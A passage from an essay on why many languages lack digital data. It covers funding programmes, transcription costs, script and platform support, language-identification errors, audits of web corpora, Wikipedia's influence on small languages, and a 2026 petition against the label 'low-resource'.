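Lithuania then spent its own money on two programmes to promote digital Lithuanian between 2014 and 2020, at least one of them with help from European structural funds. When IARPA included Lithuanian in MATERIAL, Rubino found that a "relative wealth of resources" made up for the difficulty of its large vocabulary. The timing fits the idea that the programmes worked. But Rubino was comparing Lithuanian with languages such as Somali and Tagalog, so Lithuanian may still have been as far behind Basque as before.

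A language can do without a special funding programme if the ordinary institutions that produce writing already work in it, as they do in Italian. *The European Language Technology Landscape in 2020* dates Italy's last funding programme for language technology to 1999–2001, and notes that the national research programme for 2015–2020 never mentions language. Yet Keet and Khumalo rate Italian well above isiXhosa. Italy's publishers, broadcasters and tens of millions of internet users produce Italian text with or without a government plan for the language.

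South Africa has made more deliberate efforts to support languages that lack this advantage. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, mentions a 2014 project that produced text corpora and basic software for ten South African languages. Eight or more years later, Keet and Khumalo still rated isiXhosa low and isiNdebele lower. The project may well have helped, but one set of corpora did not make up for having few trained researchers and little funding afterwards.

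### New grants for African languages

Foundations and technology companies have recently become major funders of African language data. In January 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a network of African researchers, invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) lists the backers as Google's charitable arm, the Gates Foundation, the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre.

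A further call, LINGUA Africa, followed in May with support from Microsoft, Google and the Gates Foundation. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) gives the terms as $50,000 to $250,000 in cash for each project, plus up to $400,000 in cloud computing credits. In August the organisers announced 26 winners from more than 800 applications, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). About 85% of the applications came from Africa. Only about 3% succeeded, so a lack of people willing to do the work evidently did not limit the programme.

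The projects listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* cover more than 50 languages and dialects with over 500 million speakers in 47 countries. Five projects include Kiswahili, and four each include Hausa, Wolof and Kinyarwanda, so large languages still attract the most interest. But the list also includes Tanzanian Sign Language and two small languages, Tjwao and Doma, that would probably have failed every test the American agencies used. Most of the projects are designed for a specific use, such as talking to nurses or advising farmers. One plans to turn community newsrooms in several countries into a continuing source of data, which could outlast a grant better than a single recording campaign.

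The sums are small. TechBuild.Africa's *Microsoft, Partners Announce $1 Million+ 'LINGUA Africa Open Call' Program* gives only a minimum for the total, but on the published terms, 26 grants would cost between $1.3 million and $6.5 million in cash, or at most $130,000 for each of 50 languages. Iceland spent more than 100 times that maximum on a single language. It is too early to say what data the projects will produce, since the winners have had their money for a few months at most.

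The most ambitious promise came on 21 September 2026. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) names 60 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, the World Bank and India's Bhashini. AI models now serve the languages of an estimated 3.4 billion people poorly, and the signatories want these people to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to build open datasets, track progress with benchmarks, and turn the data into working tools.

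The commitment does not specify a sum of money, and the signatories will spend the next year working out how to govern the coalition. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised. The foundation had pledged $1 billion the week before for AI in health, education and farming generally, so it would be wrong to count that as a budget for language data.

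If some 320 languages cover about 80% of the world's population, the signatories could also reach 3.4 billion people by working on only a few hundred well-chosen languages. That may be the right priority for a foundation that wants to help as many people as possible, but it would do little for the 6,000 or more languages with fewer than a million speakers.

The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the text of the commitment, states that the barrier is no longer technology and that overcoming it "requires a decision". This is close to the institutional explanation, and some of the companies that made the earlier decisions have signed the commitment. The text also acknowledges that people need electricity, internet connections and cheap devices, which a dataset does not provide.

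### What an hour of transcribed speech costs

Transcription can take far more work than recording. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports a month-long study in Mali in which ten native speakers of Bambara corrected machine transcripts of 53 hours of speech. Each hour of speech took 30 hours to correct in laboratory conditions and 36 in the field. At the laboratory rate, all 53 hours would take 1,590 hours to correct, or about a month of full-time work for each of the ten people.

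If a transcriber costs $5 an hour, including supervision and equipment, transcribing an hour of speech in the field would cost $180. The $5 rate is an assumption, and the $180 leaves out the cost of making the recordings. The largest LINGUA Africa grant, $250,000, would pay for nearly 1,400 hours of transcribed speech if the project spent it on nothing else. If a transcriber costs $20 an hour, each hour of speech would cost $720 to transcribe, and the grant would cover about 350 hours.

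LDC paid an average of 28 cents a word in 2003, which gives a comparable estimate for text. Prices have changed since then, and rare languages may cost more, but the figure comes from an actual programme. The table applies these rates to amounts of data mentioned earlier, assuming 15 words per sentence.

| What a funder might buy | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enough speech for a basic recogniser in most languages | 10 hours | $1,800 |
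| Enough translation to leave the "extremely low-resource" class | 40,000 sentence pairs | $168,000 |
| Enough translation to leave the "low-resource" class | 1 million sentence pairs | $4.2 million |
| The text Google's translation service preferred in 2013 | 1 billion words | $280 million |

A single grant could cover the first two rows, and a small country could afford the third. The fourth costs far more than anyone is likely to spend on commissioned text in one language. Engineers got a billion words of Italian by collecting web text that people had written for other reasons, not by paying translators.

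Recording can also far outpace transcription. ABC News reports that Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India. At the Bambara rate of 30 hours of work per hour of speech, transcribing all of it would take 4.5 million hours, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year. Better speech recognition for languages such as Hindi would reduce the work considerably, but it would help least with the dialects the project most needs to record.

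### Too few people to check the results

Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria who has long worked in African NLP, thinks there is a shortage of people who can judge models as well as of data. Marivate's "Annotation Scarcity Paradox" is the friction that arises when developers can build and scale models faster than communities can supply these people. Automatic scores once gave at least a rough idea of a system's quality, but judging a chatbot's medical advice in Dinka requires someone who knows the language well, including what would sound rude or misleading, and has time to read the answers.

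Coverage counts partly support this. Of 2,144 African languages, at least 150 have some form of speech recognition, but fewer than 80 appear in any NLP benchmark, so at least 70 have speech recognition but no benchmark. Meta's translation team likewise had people check only a small fraction of what its system covers.

Benchmarks can contain mistakes that only speakers of the language will notice. Marivate cites a 2024 paper that corrected the translations for four African languages in FLORES, a widely used test set. Developers sometimes use one language model instead of speakers to grade another, but the grading model has usually been trained on little text in the language too.

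The counts don't prove that a lack of evaluators caused the lack of benchmarks. Marivate reviewed selected papers and did not count how many qualified people each language has, or how many would accept the work for better pay. Igbo, with 30 million speakers, surely has enough competent readers, so its shortage may just be due to wages and training, while Tjwao may have too few qualified people at any wage.

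Marivate mainly wants researchers to stop extracting data from communities in one-off projects, and instead to share ownership of the data with them and evaluate models together. These partnerships need long-term funding. A company can release a new model every few months, but training a linguist takes years, and a team that breaks up when its grant ends has to start again with the next one. Marivate suggests endowments like those of open-source software foundations, a share of revenue from companies that use a community's data, or finance from development banks. By this standard, Iceland's follow-up budget may matter as much as its first €20 million.

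### Why the success of funding does not prove the cause

These programmes leave little doubt that money can produce labelled data, transcribed speech and parallel text in languages with many speakers. Babel produced transcribed speech in 26 languages that differ in script, history and their speakers' incomes. Appen recorded 204 hours of Javanese, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that something about the language itself explains a lack of speech data.

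The fact that funding can produce data does not show that a lack of money caused the shortage. A rich organisation could pay people to write a million words of Nynorsk, but Norwegians would still have written less Nynorsk than Bokmål because they prefer Bokmål. IARPA's success with Javanese suggests that the agency could have paid for a corpus sooner, but it had no duty to do so, and it would be odd to blame it for the earlier gap.

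Iceland's government meets that part of the test, since it had the means and a responsibility to Icelandic speakers. If it had refused to pay, one could fairly have called the missing software a result of its decision. The same argument applies to states such as South Africa, whose constitution contains promises about particular languages. It applies less easily to Cebuano or Quechua, unless someone can show which government had the money and what it spent the money on instead.

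The American agencies avoided languages with little writing, so their record is almost no help in judging what a large budget could do for Mandinka. LINGUA Africa may provide the first good evidence on languages as small as Tjwao, if the organisers publish what each grant produced, including the failures.

The cases also provide little evidence about the largest gap, which is in ordinary text, because no funder in these programmes tried to buy a billion words. Whether a language has that much text depends on how many people write it and how much of their writing reaches a corpus. In 2003, a quarter of a million words of Cebuano news were already on the web, but the specialists missed nearly all of them because they searched for the wrong name.

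## How digitisation and platform choices decide what becomes data

The Cebuano news that specialists overlooked in 2003 was already online, where anyone with a browser could read it. The specialists' search was the only step that failed. Text in other languages is lost at an earlier step, when nobody can type it, or at a later one, when software discards it. A small population can't explain why a corpus lacks text that people have already written, and one can often name the organisation that could have included it.

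| Step | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the script | The Unicode Consortium | Computers have no standard codes for its letters |
| Fonts and keyboards | Makers of phones and operating systems | People switch language, or write in Latin letters |
| Scanning and text recognition | Libraries and software developers | The archive holds only pictures of pages |
| Permission | Legislators, publishers, authors and communities | Developers may not use text that they can read |
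| Platform support | Technology companies | Users can't select their language |
| Crawling | Crawl operators and website owners | The text is in a private group |
| Language identification | Developers of the software | The text goes into another language's corpus |
| Filtering | Developers of the corpus | Good text disappears with the bad, or junk stays |

### Scripts, fonts and keyboards

People can't reliably exchange text in a script until Unicode assigns codes to its characters. Zaugg and colleagues report that early editions of the standard prioritised national scripts and those with commercial prospects. Adding a script often requires extensive historical research and agreement on how to represent its characters.

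Zaugg and colleagues name several languages that advocates helped to bring online, including Amharic in the Ethiopic script, the Manding languages of West Africa in N'Ko, and Fulani in Adlam. They don't say how much people wrote before and after, so these cases show that campaigns can win support but not how much text it produced. Speakers of Fulani and of Manding languages such as Bambara can also use Latin letters, so phones without Adlam or N'Ko would not by themselves have kept these languages off the web.

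A script with Unicode codes still needs fonts and a keyboard. Indian scripts have the codes but disproportionately few fonts, partly because they are hard to engineer and partly because software companies long saw little profit in India. Urdu readers prefer a flowing style called nastaʿlīq, which is difficult to display. According to Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a Stanford white paper from February 2026, iPhones had no Urdu keyboard until the early 2010s. Apple then showed Urdu in a simpler Arabic style until an open letter in 2014 helped persuade it to switch to nastaʿlīq. Urdu speakers could read the simpler style, so they could still write Urdu on iPhones, but Apple's choice made doing so less attractive.

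Some Sámi pupils in Norway were required by their schools to use laptops with Google's Chrome OS, which could not recognise any language outside its built-in list. Programmers had to write an extension and present the Sámi keyboard as a variant of the majority language's keyboard. Even then, they could not add a Sámi spellchecker. Norway's Sámi Parliament was already paying for open-source Sámi keyboards and spellcheckers, so the obstacle was Google's design rather than a lack of tools.

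When a keyboard lacks a letter, people often type a substitute, but software may not recognise the result. Many keyboards lack the palochka, a letter of the Chechen alphabet, so people type the digit 1 instead. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) found in *Language ID in the Wild* that their software had nearly learned the wrong character from Chechen sentences collected from native speakers. They warned that it might therefore handle correctly spelled Chechen badly.

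### Archives that software can't read or may not use

Serbian has about 11 million native speakers, and Serbia has two state supercomputers. In interviews for *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages* (Antonijević Ubois, 2026), ten specialists in Serbian language technology explained why the language still has too little data. One reason was that libraries had scanned many documents as images without text recognition, so programs can't search the text or learn from it.

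Early projects in other countries made the same choice as the libraries, because text recognition was expensive and inaccurate and librarians wanted a faithful image of each page. The libraries had not singled out Serbian, but recognition is harder for old Serbian print. UNDP's *Preserving the Past to Shape an Inclusive Digital Future in Serbia* lists old typefaces, mixed alphabets, uneven scans and complicated layouts among the problems for software trained mainly on English and other well-supported languages.

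The National Library of Serbia therefore had a digital library whose full text nobody could search. COBISS's *Lorya* describes a tool that now cleans up the images, identifies the page layout, recognises the text and corrects errors. The United Nations Development Programme, the library and a Belgrade mathematical institute launched it in April 2026 with French and Japanese support, according to UNDP's *LORYA Launched* (2026). The old periodicals already existed, so the shortage of searchable text had little to do with how many people write Serbian.

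South Africa had a similar delay. Keet and Khumalo report that the scanning errors that turned isiZulu words into English ones held up the isiZulu National Corpus. Researchers have since developed text recognition for 11 South African languages.

Copyright can keep a book out of a corpus even after it has been scanned. Serbian law has no equivalent of the European Union's 2019 exception, which lets developers mine text for AI training unless the owner objects. When Antonijević Ubois asked a computational linguist why Serbian had no larger corpus of good quality, the linguist answered, "Copyright". In Wales and Iceland, researchers worked with publishers and writers' associations to get permission to use texts free of charge. These agreements, which required negotiation more than money, may partly explain why Icelandic has done so well.

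The interviews are better evidence of what frustrates specialists than of how much text each obstacle keeps out. All ten interviewees came from a small professional community that would benefit from more support for Serbian. One said the data "simply doesn't exist", but also estimated that the largest collection of South Slavic text contains 7 to 9 billion words of Serbian. That is several times the billion words Google wanted for a translation system in 2013, though English models train on 3 to 14 trillion. A comparison with Croatian, which is closely related and falls under EU law, could show whether the missing exception makes much difference.

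Rights holders can also withdraw permission. Researchers may no longer use JW300, a parallel corpus from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website that carried 417 language codes. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of a growing trend that especially affects the best and most popular sources. A religious publisher has the right to make that decision, as the Kanien'kéha community had over its recordings, but the decision affects many languages for which religious text is most of what developers have.

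### What AI tools now do for digitisation

Pava and colleagues report that text recognition at least halves the time needed to transcribe a document by hand. It is still less accurate for non-Latin scripts, but developers can improve it greatly with a small number of labelled pages, or with artificial images of text. Even output that still contains errors has improved machine translation.

Speech recognition saves time in the same way. Transcribing an hour of speech by hand can take up to 60 hours. Bambara speakers in Mali needed 30 to 36 hours to correct machine transcripts of the same amount of speech. Software may therefore save up to half of the work, though the two figures come from different settings and a lot of manual work remains.

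Other tools help before a language has any digital text. Software that matches letters to sounds can reveal inconsistencies in a proposed spelling system. Image generators may be able to draw a whole font from a few sample characters. This would help with the Naxi Dongba script of southern China, which has more than 1,000 characters. Researchers at Dartmouth trained GPT-4 Turbo on expert-checked text in Nüshu, a script that Yao women in China used in the 19th century, then used the model to expand a Nüshu–Chinese corpus.

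The white paper acknowledges that there is little agreement on how widely people use these tools or which work best. It also argues that persuading technology companies to adopt an existing font or keyboard is often the harder problem. No AI tool would have helped the Sámi pupils, for example, because they could not have installed it on Chrome OS.

### Languages that a platform doesn't list

Occhini and colleagues note that when Microsoft added Klingon to its Bing translator in 2013, widely spoken languages such as Igbo, Somali and Cantonese still had no machine translation. Klingon, an invented language with no native speakers, can hardly have had more text than Somali, so a shortage of data did not stop Microsoft from offering a translator when it wanted to. The case doesn't show that Microsoft rejected Somali in favour of Klingon, or that a Somali system of the same quality would have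 been good enough for a clinic, where, unlike with Klingon, a bad translation can do harm.

When a platform leaves out a language, it can mistake text in that language for another, as happens with Louisiana Creole. A few thousand people speak it, and those trying to revive it write to each other on Facebook and Discord. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, report that automatic translation often treats these messages as French and garbles them. Google Translate identified one Creole sentence they tested as Bambara. Users can correct such a mistake only by choosing a language from the menu, which doesn't include Louisiana Creole. Dent and colleagues argue that a company could let people label a text as Louisiana Creole without promising to translate it. Those labels would take little effort to provide and would help others find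 the text later.

It is harder to show that platform support leads people to write more. Pava and colleagues state that languages people can't write digitally are less likely to be written at all. This is certainly true in the extreme case, because nobody can post in a script that their phone can't display. For a language that people can already type with some effort, the claim is an assumption. Zaugg and colleagues point out that support may not lead to use, because bilingual people who have spent years writing in a better-supported language may not switch back. Iceland's second government plan promoted tools that already existed, which suggests the same difficulty.

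Content moderation could increase or reduce how much people write. Some people may stop posting where hate speech and false news go unchecked, but the reports of poor moderation that Zaugg and colleagues cite cover harm to people, not the volume of text. Similarly, if an advertising network doesn't accept pages in Hausa, a Nigerian publisher has a reason to write in English instead, but this doesn't establish how many Hausa articles are missing.

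Researchers could test these links by comparing the amount of public text in a language before and after a platform adds it. They could date the change with the method of *Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale* (2022), which collects lists of supported languages from the websites of 143 digital tools. They would also need to track a similar language that the platform did not add, because otherwise it would be hard to separate the effect of support from the general growth of the internet.

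### How a small error swamps a rare language

Common Crawl leaves out sites whose owners opt out of crawling. Privacy law and platforms' contracts also prevent researchers from accessing much of what people write on social media, where languages with little formal writing are most likely to appear. Developers sort the remaining pages with language identification software, which predicts the language of each text and so determines which corpus it enters.

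Language identification software can do very well on ordinary tests but poorly on text from the web. Caswell and colleagues at Google trained an identifier for 1,629 languages that averaged 90.4 out of 100 on F1, a score that falls if the software mislabels text or misses it. When they used a similar one to collect text from the web, human judges found that for many of the smaller languages, only about 5% of the text was in the right language.

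The main reason is arithmetic. Let *x* be the share of web pages in a language, *r* the share of those pages that the software finds, and *f* the share of all other pages that it wrongly assigns to the language. The share of the resulting corpus that is really in the language is

*xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Caswell and colleagues consider a hypothetical web of 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language. Language-identification software that finds 99% of these and wrongly accepts 0.01% of the others would collect 9,900 correct pages and 10 million wrong ones. The table adds two larger languages at the same error rates.

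| Pages in the language | Correct pages found | Wrong pages included | Share of corpus in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 10 million | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 9.9 million | 10 million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 990 million | 9.9 million | 99% |

The software is equally good in all three cases, but only the largest language gets a usable corpus. For the smallest corpus to be 90% correct, the software could wrongly accept at most 1,100 pages, or about one in 90 million.

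The errors are also systematic. Half of the Oromo corpus that Caswell and colleagues collected was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because that word's letter sequences are common in Oromo. Much of their Chechen corpus was Russian with a space between every letter. Their Uyghur corpus was mostly Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic letters, because they had trained the software to recognise those two languages only in Cyrillic. Even the corpus for Cherokee, which has its own script, included English text written with Cherokee letters by people who thought the characters looked decorative.

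A developer can avoid most of these mistakes by setting the software to treat rare languages as unlikely, but it then misses genuine text in those languages. Dent and colleagues give an example in which 40% of texts are in English and one in a million is in the rare language. A particular text is 100 times more likely to occur in the rare language than in English, but the combined odds still favour English by 4,000 to 1. If the text came from an online group where half the messages were in the rare language, and the software took this into account, the odds would favour that language by 100 to 1.

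Dent and colleagues therefore call the poor coverage "largely self-imposed". Some older language identifiers accepted hints such as the website's address, but the newer ones in most data pipelines can't easily use them. Researchers have little reason to change this because conferences reward new methods more than careful use of old ones. The argument is persuasive for a known Creole forum, but context helps less with a stray page on a general website. Dent and colleagues also did not build a system to show how much text their approach would recover.

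Language identifiers have improved since 2020, though less on web text than on clean text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked more than 80 people, mostly speakers who work in NLP, to label web pages in 109 languages. GlotLID, the best all-round identifier in their comparison, scored 93.0 on Bible text and 68.6 on these pages, counting only the languages it covers. No system scored above 75 on all six of their test collections. On African languages in a smaller combined test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6, though later models may do better than GPT-5.

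The gap between Bible text and web text exists because, for most languages beyond the first few hundred, developers have only religious writing to train an identifier on. GlotLID also tends to pick out religious pages when it sorts the web. Corpora in small languages may therefore be full of scripture partly because the software identifies scripture best, and partly because missionaries wrote so much of it.

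### What audits of web corpora found

In 2021, most people who downloaded the corpora still could not see most of these errors. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five widely used collections. Three of the collections (CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix) contain parallel data, and the other two (OSCAR and mC4) contain monolingual text.

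| Collection | Corpora checked | Acceptable lines, average per corpus | Acceptable lines, weighted by size | Corpora less than half acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

Of the 205 corpora, 87 were less than half usable, and 15 had no acceptable lines. Much of the "Shona" in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a Ghanaian language. Only 5% of the Javanese lines in CCAligned were acceptable. Every sampled line of Urdu in its own script was acceptable, compared with 0.5% in the corpus of Urdu in Latin letters, so the software evidently couldn't find Urdu typed that way. JW300, which the team checked separately for wrong labels, listed 48 sign languages. Their files contained ordinary text, mostly in English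 or Spanish, probably because the web pages included videos with a sign language interpreter.

The weighted column shows why few people had noticed. More than 63% of the sentences in mC4 are in eight large languages with nearly perfect text, so a developer who looks at random sentences sees few problems. The volunteers deliberately checked many of the smallest corpora, and some volunteers didn't know the language they were checking. Their figures are therefore a good warning about small corpora but not an estimate for all of them.

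Stricter filtering also removes genuine text. When Kreutzer and colleagues tried a better language identifier on the worst parts of CCAligned, the share of Lingala lines that were really in Lingala rose from 8% to 80%, and the share for Oromo rose from 2% to 33%. But they estimated that the filter also threw away half of the genuine sentences in each language. It reduced each corpus from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 for Lingala and 1,000 for Oromo, which is probably too few to build anything with.

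For 21 languages, they also compared the corpora with the quality of a translation system trained on similar data. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of good lines, 0.66 with corpus size, and 0.73 with the estimated number of good lines. A corpus in which half the lines are bad can therefore still be useful if it is large.

Later audits have mostly confirmed the earlier findings for the older collections. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of corpora in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, cites Kreutzer and colleagues' finding that 12% of the Lombard pairs in WikiMatrix were usable. In a separate 2024 check of Lombard samples from three of the same collections, 12.8% were correct.

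Newer collections have better filters but still process many languages the same way. FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages, and its developers added an extra filter to remove text from closely related languages only where they measured more than 10% contamination. They asked users to check the languages they know. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, did this for Slovak, which has about five million speakers. They had a language model search the 26.5 million Slovak documents for systematic faults, then asked a native speaker to judge samples without knowing where they came from.

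The most serious problem was a set of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, which made up about 5% of the documents and 12% of the words. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages defective, yet the pages had passed every filter. No language identifier would catch such text, because it is in more or less the right language. Documents in Czech, or in a mixture of Czech and Slovak, made up a few tenths of a per cent at most, though the search may have missed some.

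Each search cost less than $3, and the resulting tests check the whole corpus in under a second. A simpler method, which showed the same model a well-chosen sample of pages, confirmed more faults for less than half the price. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to publish a corpus without inspecting it. But someone who knows the language still has to judge the results. In the Slovak study, one of the model's seven findings lacked support from the speaker's labels.

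### Wikipedia's influence on small languages

Wikipedia is often the first source that developers use for a language with little data. Its licence allows reuse, and each edition is labelled by language, which seems to avoid the problem of identifying what language a text is in. Developers have used it to train language identifiers, to make the 135 million sentence pairs in WikiMatrix, and to build tests of how well software recognises names in 282 languages. One mistake in a small edition can therefore affect the training data, the software that sorts that data by language, and the test meant to catch errors.

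Language labels can also be wrong. The Wikipedia edition in Alemannic, a group of German dialects, uses the code "als", which the international standard assigns to a form of Albanian. The web corpus OSCAR copied the mistake and listed Alemannic text under the Albanian code.

WikiMatrix has a subtler fault, which is that its software paired similar sentences from different language editions of Wikipedia, where articles on the same topic are usually written separately. For example, it matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. On average, 68% of the WikiMatrix lines that Kreutzer and colleagues checked were wrong translations, including mismatches like this one.

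Machine translation can compound such errors. Suppose a contributor who doesn't know a language runs English articles through a weak translation system and posts the results. The edition looks bigger, so developers train the next system on it, and that system learns the earlier one's mistakes. A large edition like the German one has thousands of readers who would soon correct the mistakes, but a small edition may have nobody to do so.

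Serbia offers an example from outside Wikipedia. One of Antonijević Ubois's interviewees said that the state-funded AI institute had trained a model on text it had machine-translated from English instead of on texts by Serbian writers. The model then produced invented words such as *affekcija*, from the English "affection". If people post such words online, the words can enter the next Serbian corpus.

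In Wikidata, the database that Wikipedia's volunteers also maintain, automatically copied labels can outnumber a small language's own. Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, examined these labels, which name people, places and other things. Inuktitut had 25,222 labels, but 97% were identical to the English ones and only 429 used the official Inuktitut syllabic script. For Tigrinya, a language of more than nine million people, 269 of 539 labels were in its own Ethiopic script. Asturian, a minority language in Spain, had the fourth-largest number of labels of any language.

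Lignos and colleagues suspect that automated accounts copied the labels. For Asturian, identical labels are weak evidence of copying, because Spanish names often look the same as English ones. The Inuktitut case is clearer, and a common data-cleaning method fails on it. Keeping only the most common script would delete the 429 correct labels and leave the copies.

A small Wikipedia edition can also be excellent. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a filtered Somali corpus, thanks the Somali Wikipedia community in its acknowledgements for "maintaining the cleanest Somali text on the web". That isn't a measurement, but Kreutzer and colleagues found that Somali was among the African languages with the worst web corpora. The number of people who look after an edition probably affects its quality more than its size does.

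Global Voices' *Language documentation needs community rights, consent, and recognition* (2026) points out that most of the world's languages are mainly spoken. Wikipedia requires written citations, so its rules exclude knowledge that has only been passed on by speech. For example, an editor can't cite what a grandmother said about a local plant, although they can cite a book in another language.

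### Text that exists and text that nobody wrote

The Serbian periodicals, the genuine Lingala sentences that the filter deleted and the messages in Louisiana Creole all exist, and somebody could get them into a corpus by changing a scan, a filter threshold or a menu. Few people can write Mandinka, however, and changing a filter can't recover text that nobody wrote. Recording Mandinka speakers or teaching them to write the language would take much longer.

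German bombs destroyed more than 500,000 volumes in the National Library of Serbia in 1941, including 1,424 medieval manuscripts. Antonijević Ubois treats such losses as a cause of today's shortage of data. The loss to historians was terrible, but medieval manuscripts would be of little use for training a modern chatbot, and other copies of many of the printed books presumably survived. The African broadcasters that discard their bulletins in local languages are destroying more useful training material.

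Other text should stay out of corpora. Louisiana Creole speakers may not want a company to copy their conversations, and Zaugg and colleagues warn that smaller corpora can more easily expose the people in them. Including all their text would not transform the language's position anyway, because a few thousand speakers can't write enough to train a large language model, though they could easily write enough to train a language identifier.

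A language's corpus can be empty because little text is online or because language-identification software missed the text. At the events where Ortiz Suarez and colleagues gathered labels, some participants ran out of pages in their language, but existing identifiers had chosen the pages, so the web may have held many more. An Crúbadán, a project that searched for text without relying on language identification, had found at least a little in about 2,000 languages by 2020, according to Caswell and colleagues. Companies such as Google and Meta still identify only a few hundred. Well over a thousand languages, then, had some text online that standard software could not identify, though for most of them the amount was probably small.

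Kornai's crawl found only three documents in Kanuri. Perhaps hardly anyone was writing it online at the time, or perhaps the crawl missed what people wrote, as the first searches for Cebuano did. A few Kanuri speakers who know where people write could find out in a week, for much less than the price of a new corpus.

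## Does changing the name change anything?

Calling Kanuri "digitally marginalised" instead of "low-resource" would not by itself add any data to a Kanuri corpus. People who want a new name expect it to help indirectly, by changing what researchers and funders do. They hope it will correct a false belief about why data is missing and persuade institutions to pay for more. They also want to show speakers more respect and make researchers state exactly what a language lacks.

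A name could show what a language lacks without showing who is to blame. An engineer can learn from the term "annotation-limited", for example, that a language needs labelled data, but not whose fault that is.

### The August 2026 petition

Campaigners made all four arguments in *Stop Calling Languages "Low-Resource"*, a petition they posted on Change.org on 1 August 2026. They object that the term attributes a deficit to languages and their speakers, when the blame belongs to historical exclusion, a lack of investment and biased digital infrastructure. They want journals, conferences, universities, technology companies and funders to stop using the term in publications, calls for proposals and policy reports.

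On 16 August the petition's page showed a count of 49, apparently signatures. That is far fewer than the thousands of papers in which Massoud and Ahmadi found the label or something similar, but the petition had had only two weeks to spread.

The petitioners suggest five replacements and allow others:

- infrastructure-limited processing
- annotation-limited environments
- speech-rich environments
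- architecturally excluded modalities
- digitally occluded communicative systems

"Annotation-limited environments" would suit Hebrew, which mainly needs labelled data. "Architecturally excluded modalities" could describe sign languages, which a model that accepts only text can't process. But "speech-rich" doesn't name a shortage and would fit English too, and "digitally occluded communicative systems" is vaguer than "low-resource language". None of the five proposed terms contains the word "language", so it would be awkward to call Javanese, for example, an "annotation-limited environment".

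The petition links to a paper on SSRN, a repository for research papers, as the inspiration for its arguments. *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (Tembine, Bamia and colleagues, 2025) had made a similar case about mainly spoken languages the year before. It distinguishes "low text-resource" from "low audio-resource", because a language with little writing may have large archives of recorded speech. Software that learns directly from sound could use those archives without transcripts.

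These two terms are plainer than the petition's and would help an engineer more. Kanuri, for example, had broadcasts but almost no text online. However, Tembine and colleagues do not count how many mainly spoken languages have archives of recordings.

### What researchers and funders say now

The field's institutions show little sign of dropping the label. In late November 2026, ACL Rolling Review, through which researchers submit papers to the ACL's conferences, still had a subject area called "Language Diversity and NLP for Low-resourced Languages". Authors could also mark a paper as an approach to "low-resource settings". Only the first phrase has the "-ed" that Keet and Khumalo prefer, so the organisers probably attach little importance to the difference.

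The ACL's group on endangered languages, SIGEL, lists "minority, Indigenous and low-resource languages" among its interests. The ELRA/ISCA Special Interest Group on Under-Resourced Languages, which uses the older term in its name, published 32 papers from its 2026 workshop. The publisher Frontiers was still inviting papers for a collection called *Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* three weeks after the petition appeared. The non-profit data.org also uses the label in its guide *Digitisation of Oral Data for NLP of Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

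Institutions also use "digitally disadvantaged". Pava and colleagues apply it to more than 6,000 languages. Misra and colleagues have extended "low-resource" from languages to "low resource language countries". These include Iceland, a wealthy country, though a hurried reader could take the phrase to mean poor countries.

Valentinelli (2026), in *Low-resource language*, proposes another term, "few-resource", for languages such as Italian and German, which have strong institutions but made up only a marginal share of the training data for models like GPT-3. Under this proposal, a language is high-resource only if it has a dominant or joint-dominant share of a model's data. The definition draws attention to how unequal the shares are. But a language's class would then depend on the model, and Italian could remain few-resource no matter how much Italian text developers added, if they also added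 enough English. Few readers would guess from the words alone that "few-resource" and "low-resource" mean different things.

The joint commitment that the Gates Foundation published in September 2026 also uses "low-resource languages". It describes these languages as "under-represented" in data, tools and benchmarks, and their speakers as "underserved". Using separate words for the language, the data and the people is clearer than using one word for all three. The signatories also present the remaining barrier as a matter of decisions, so they use the label and still point to institutions. Antonijević Ubois likewise uses the term while giving historical and institutional causes for the shortage of Serbian data.

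Writers can evidently use "low-resource" without blaming the language. Khanna and Li worry about what readers conclude, however, and these examples can't settle that.

### Promises of justice in research papers

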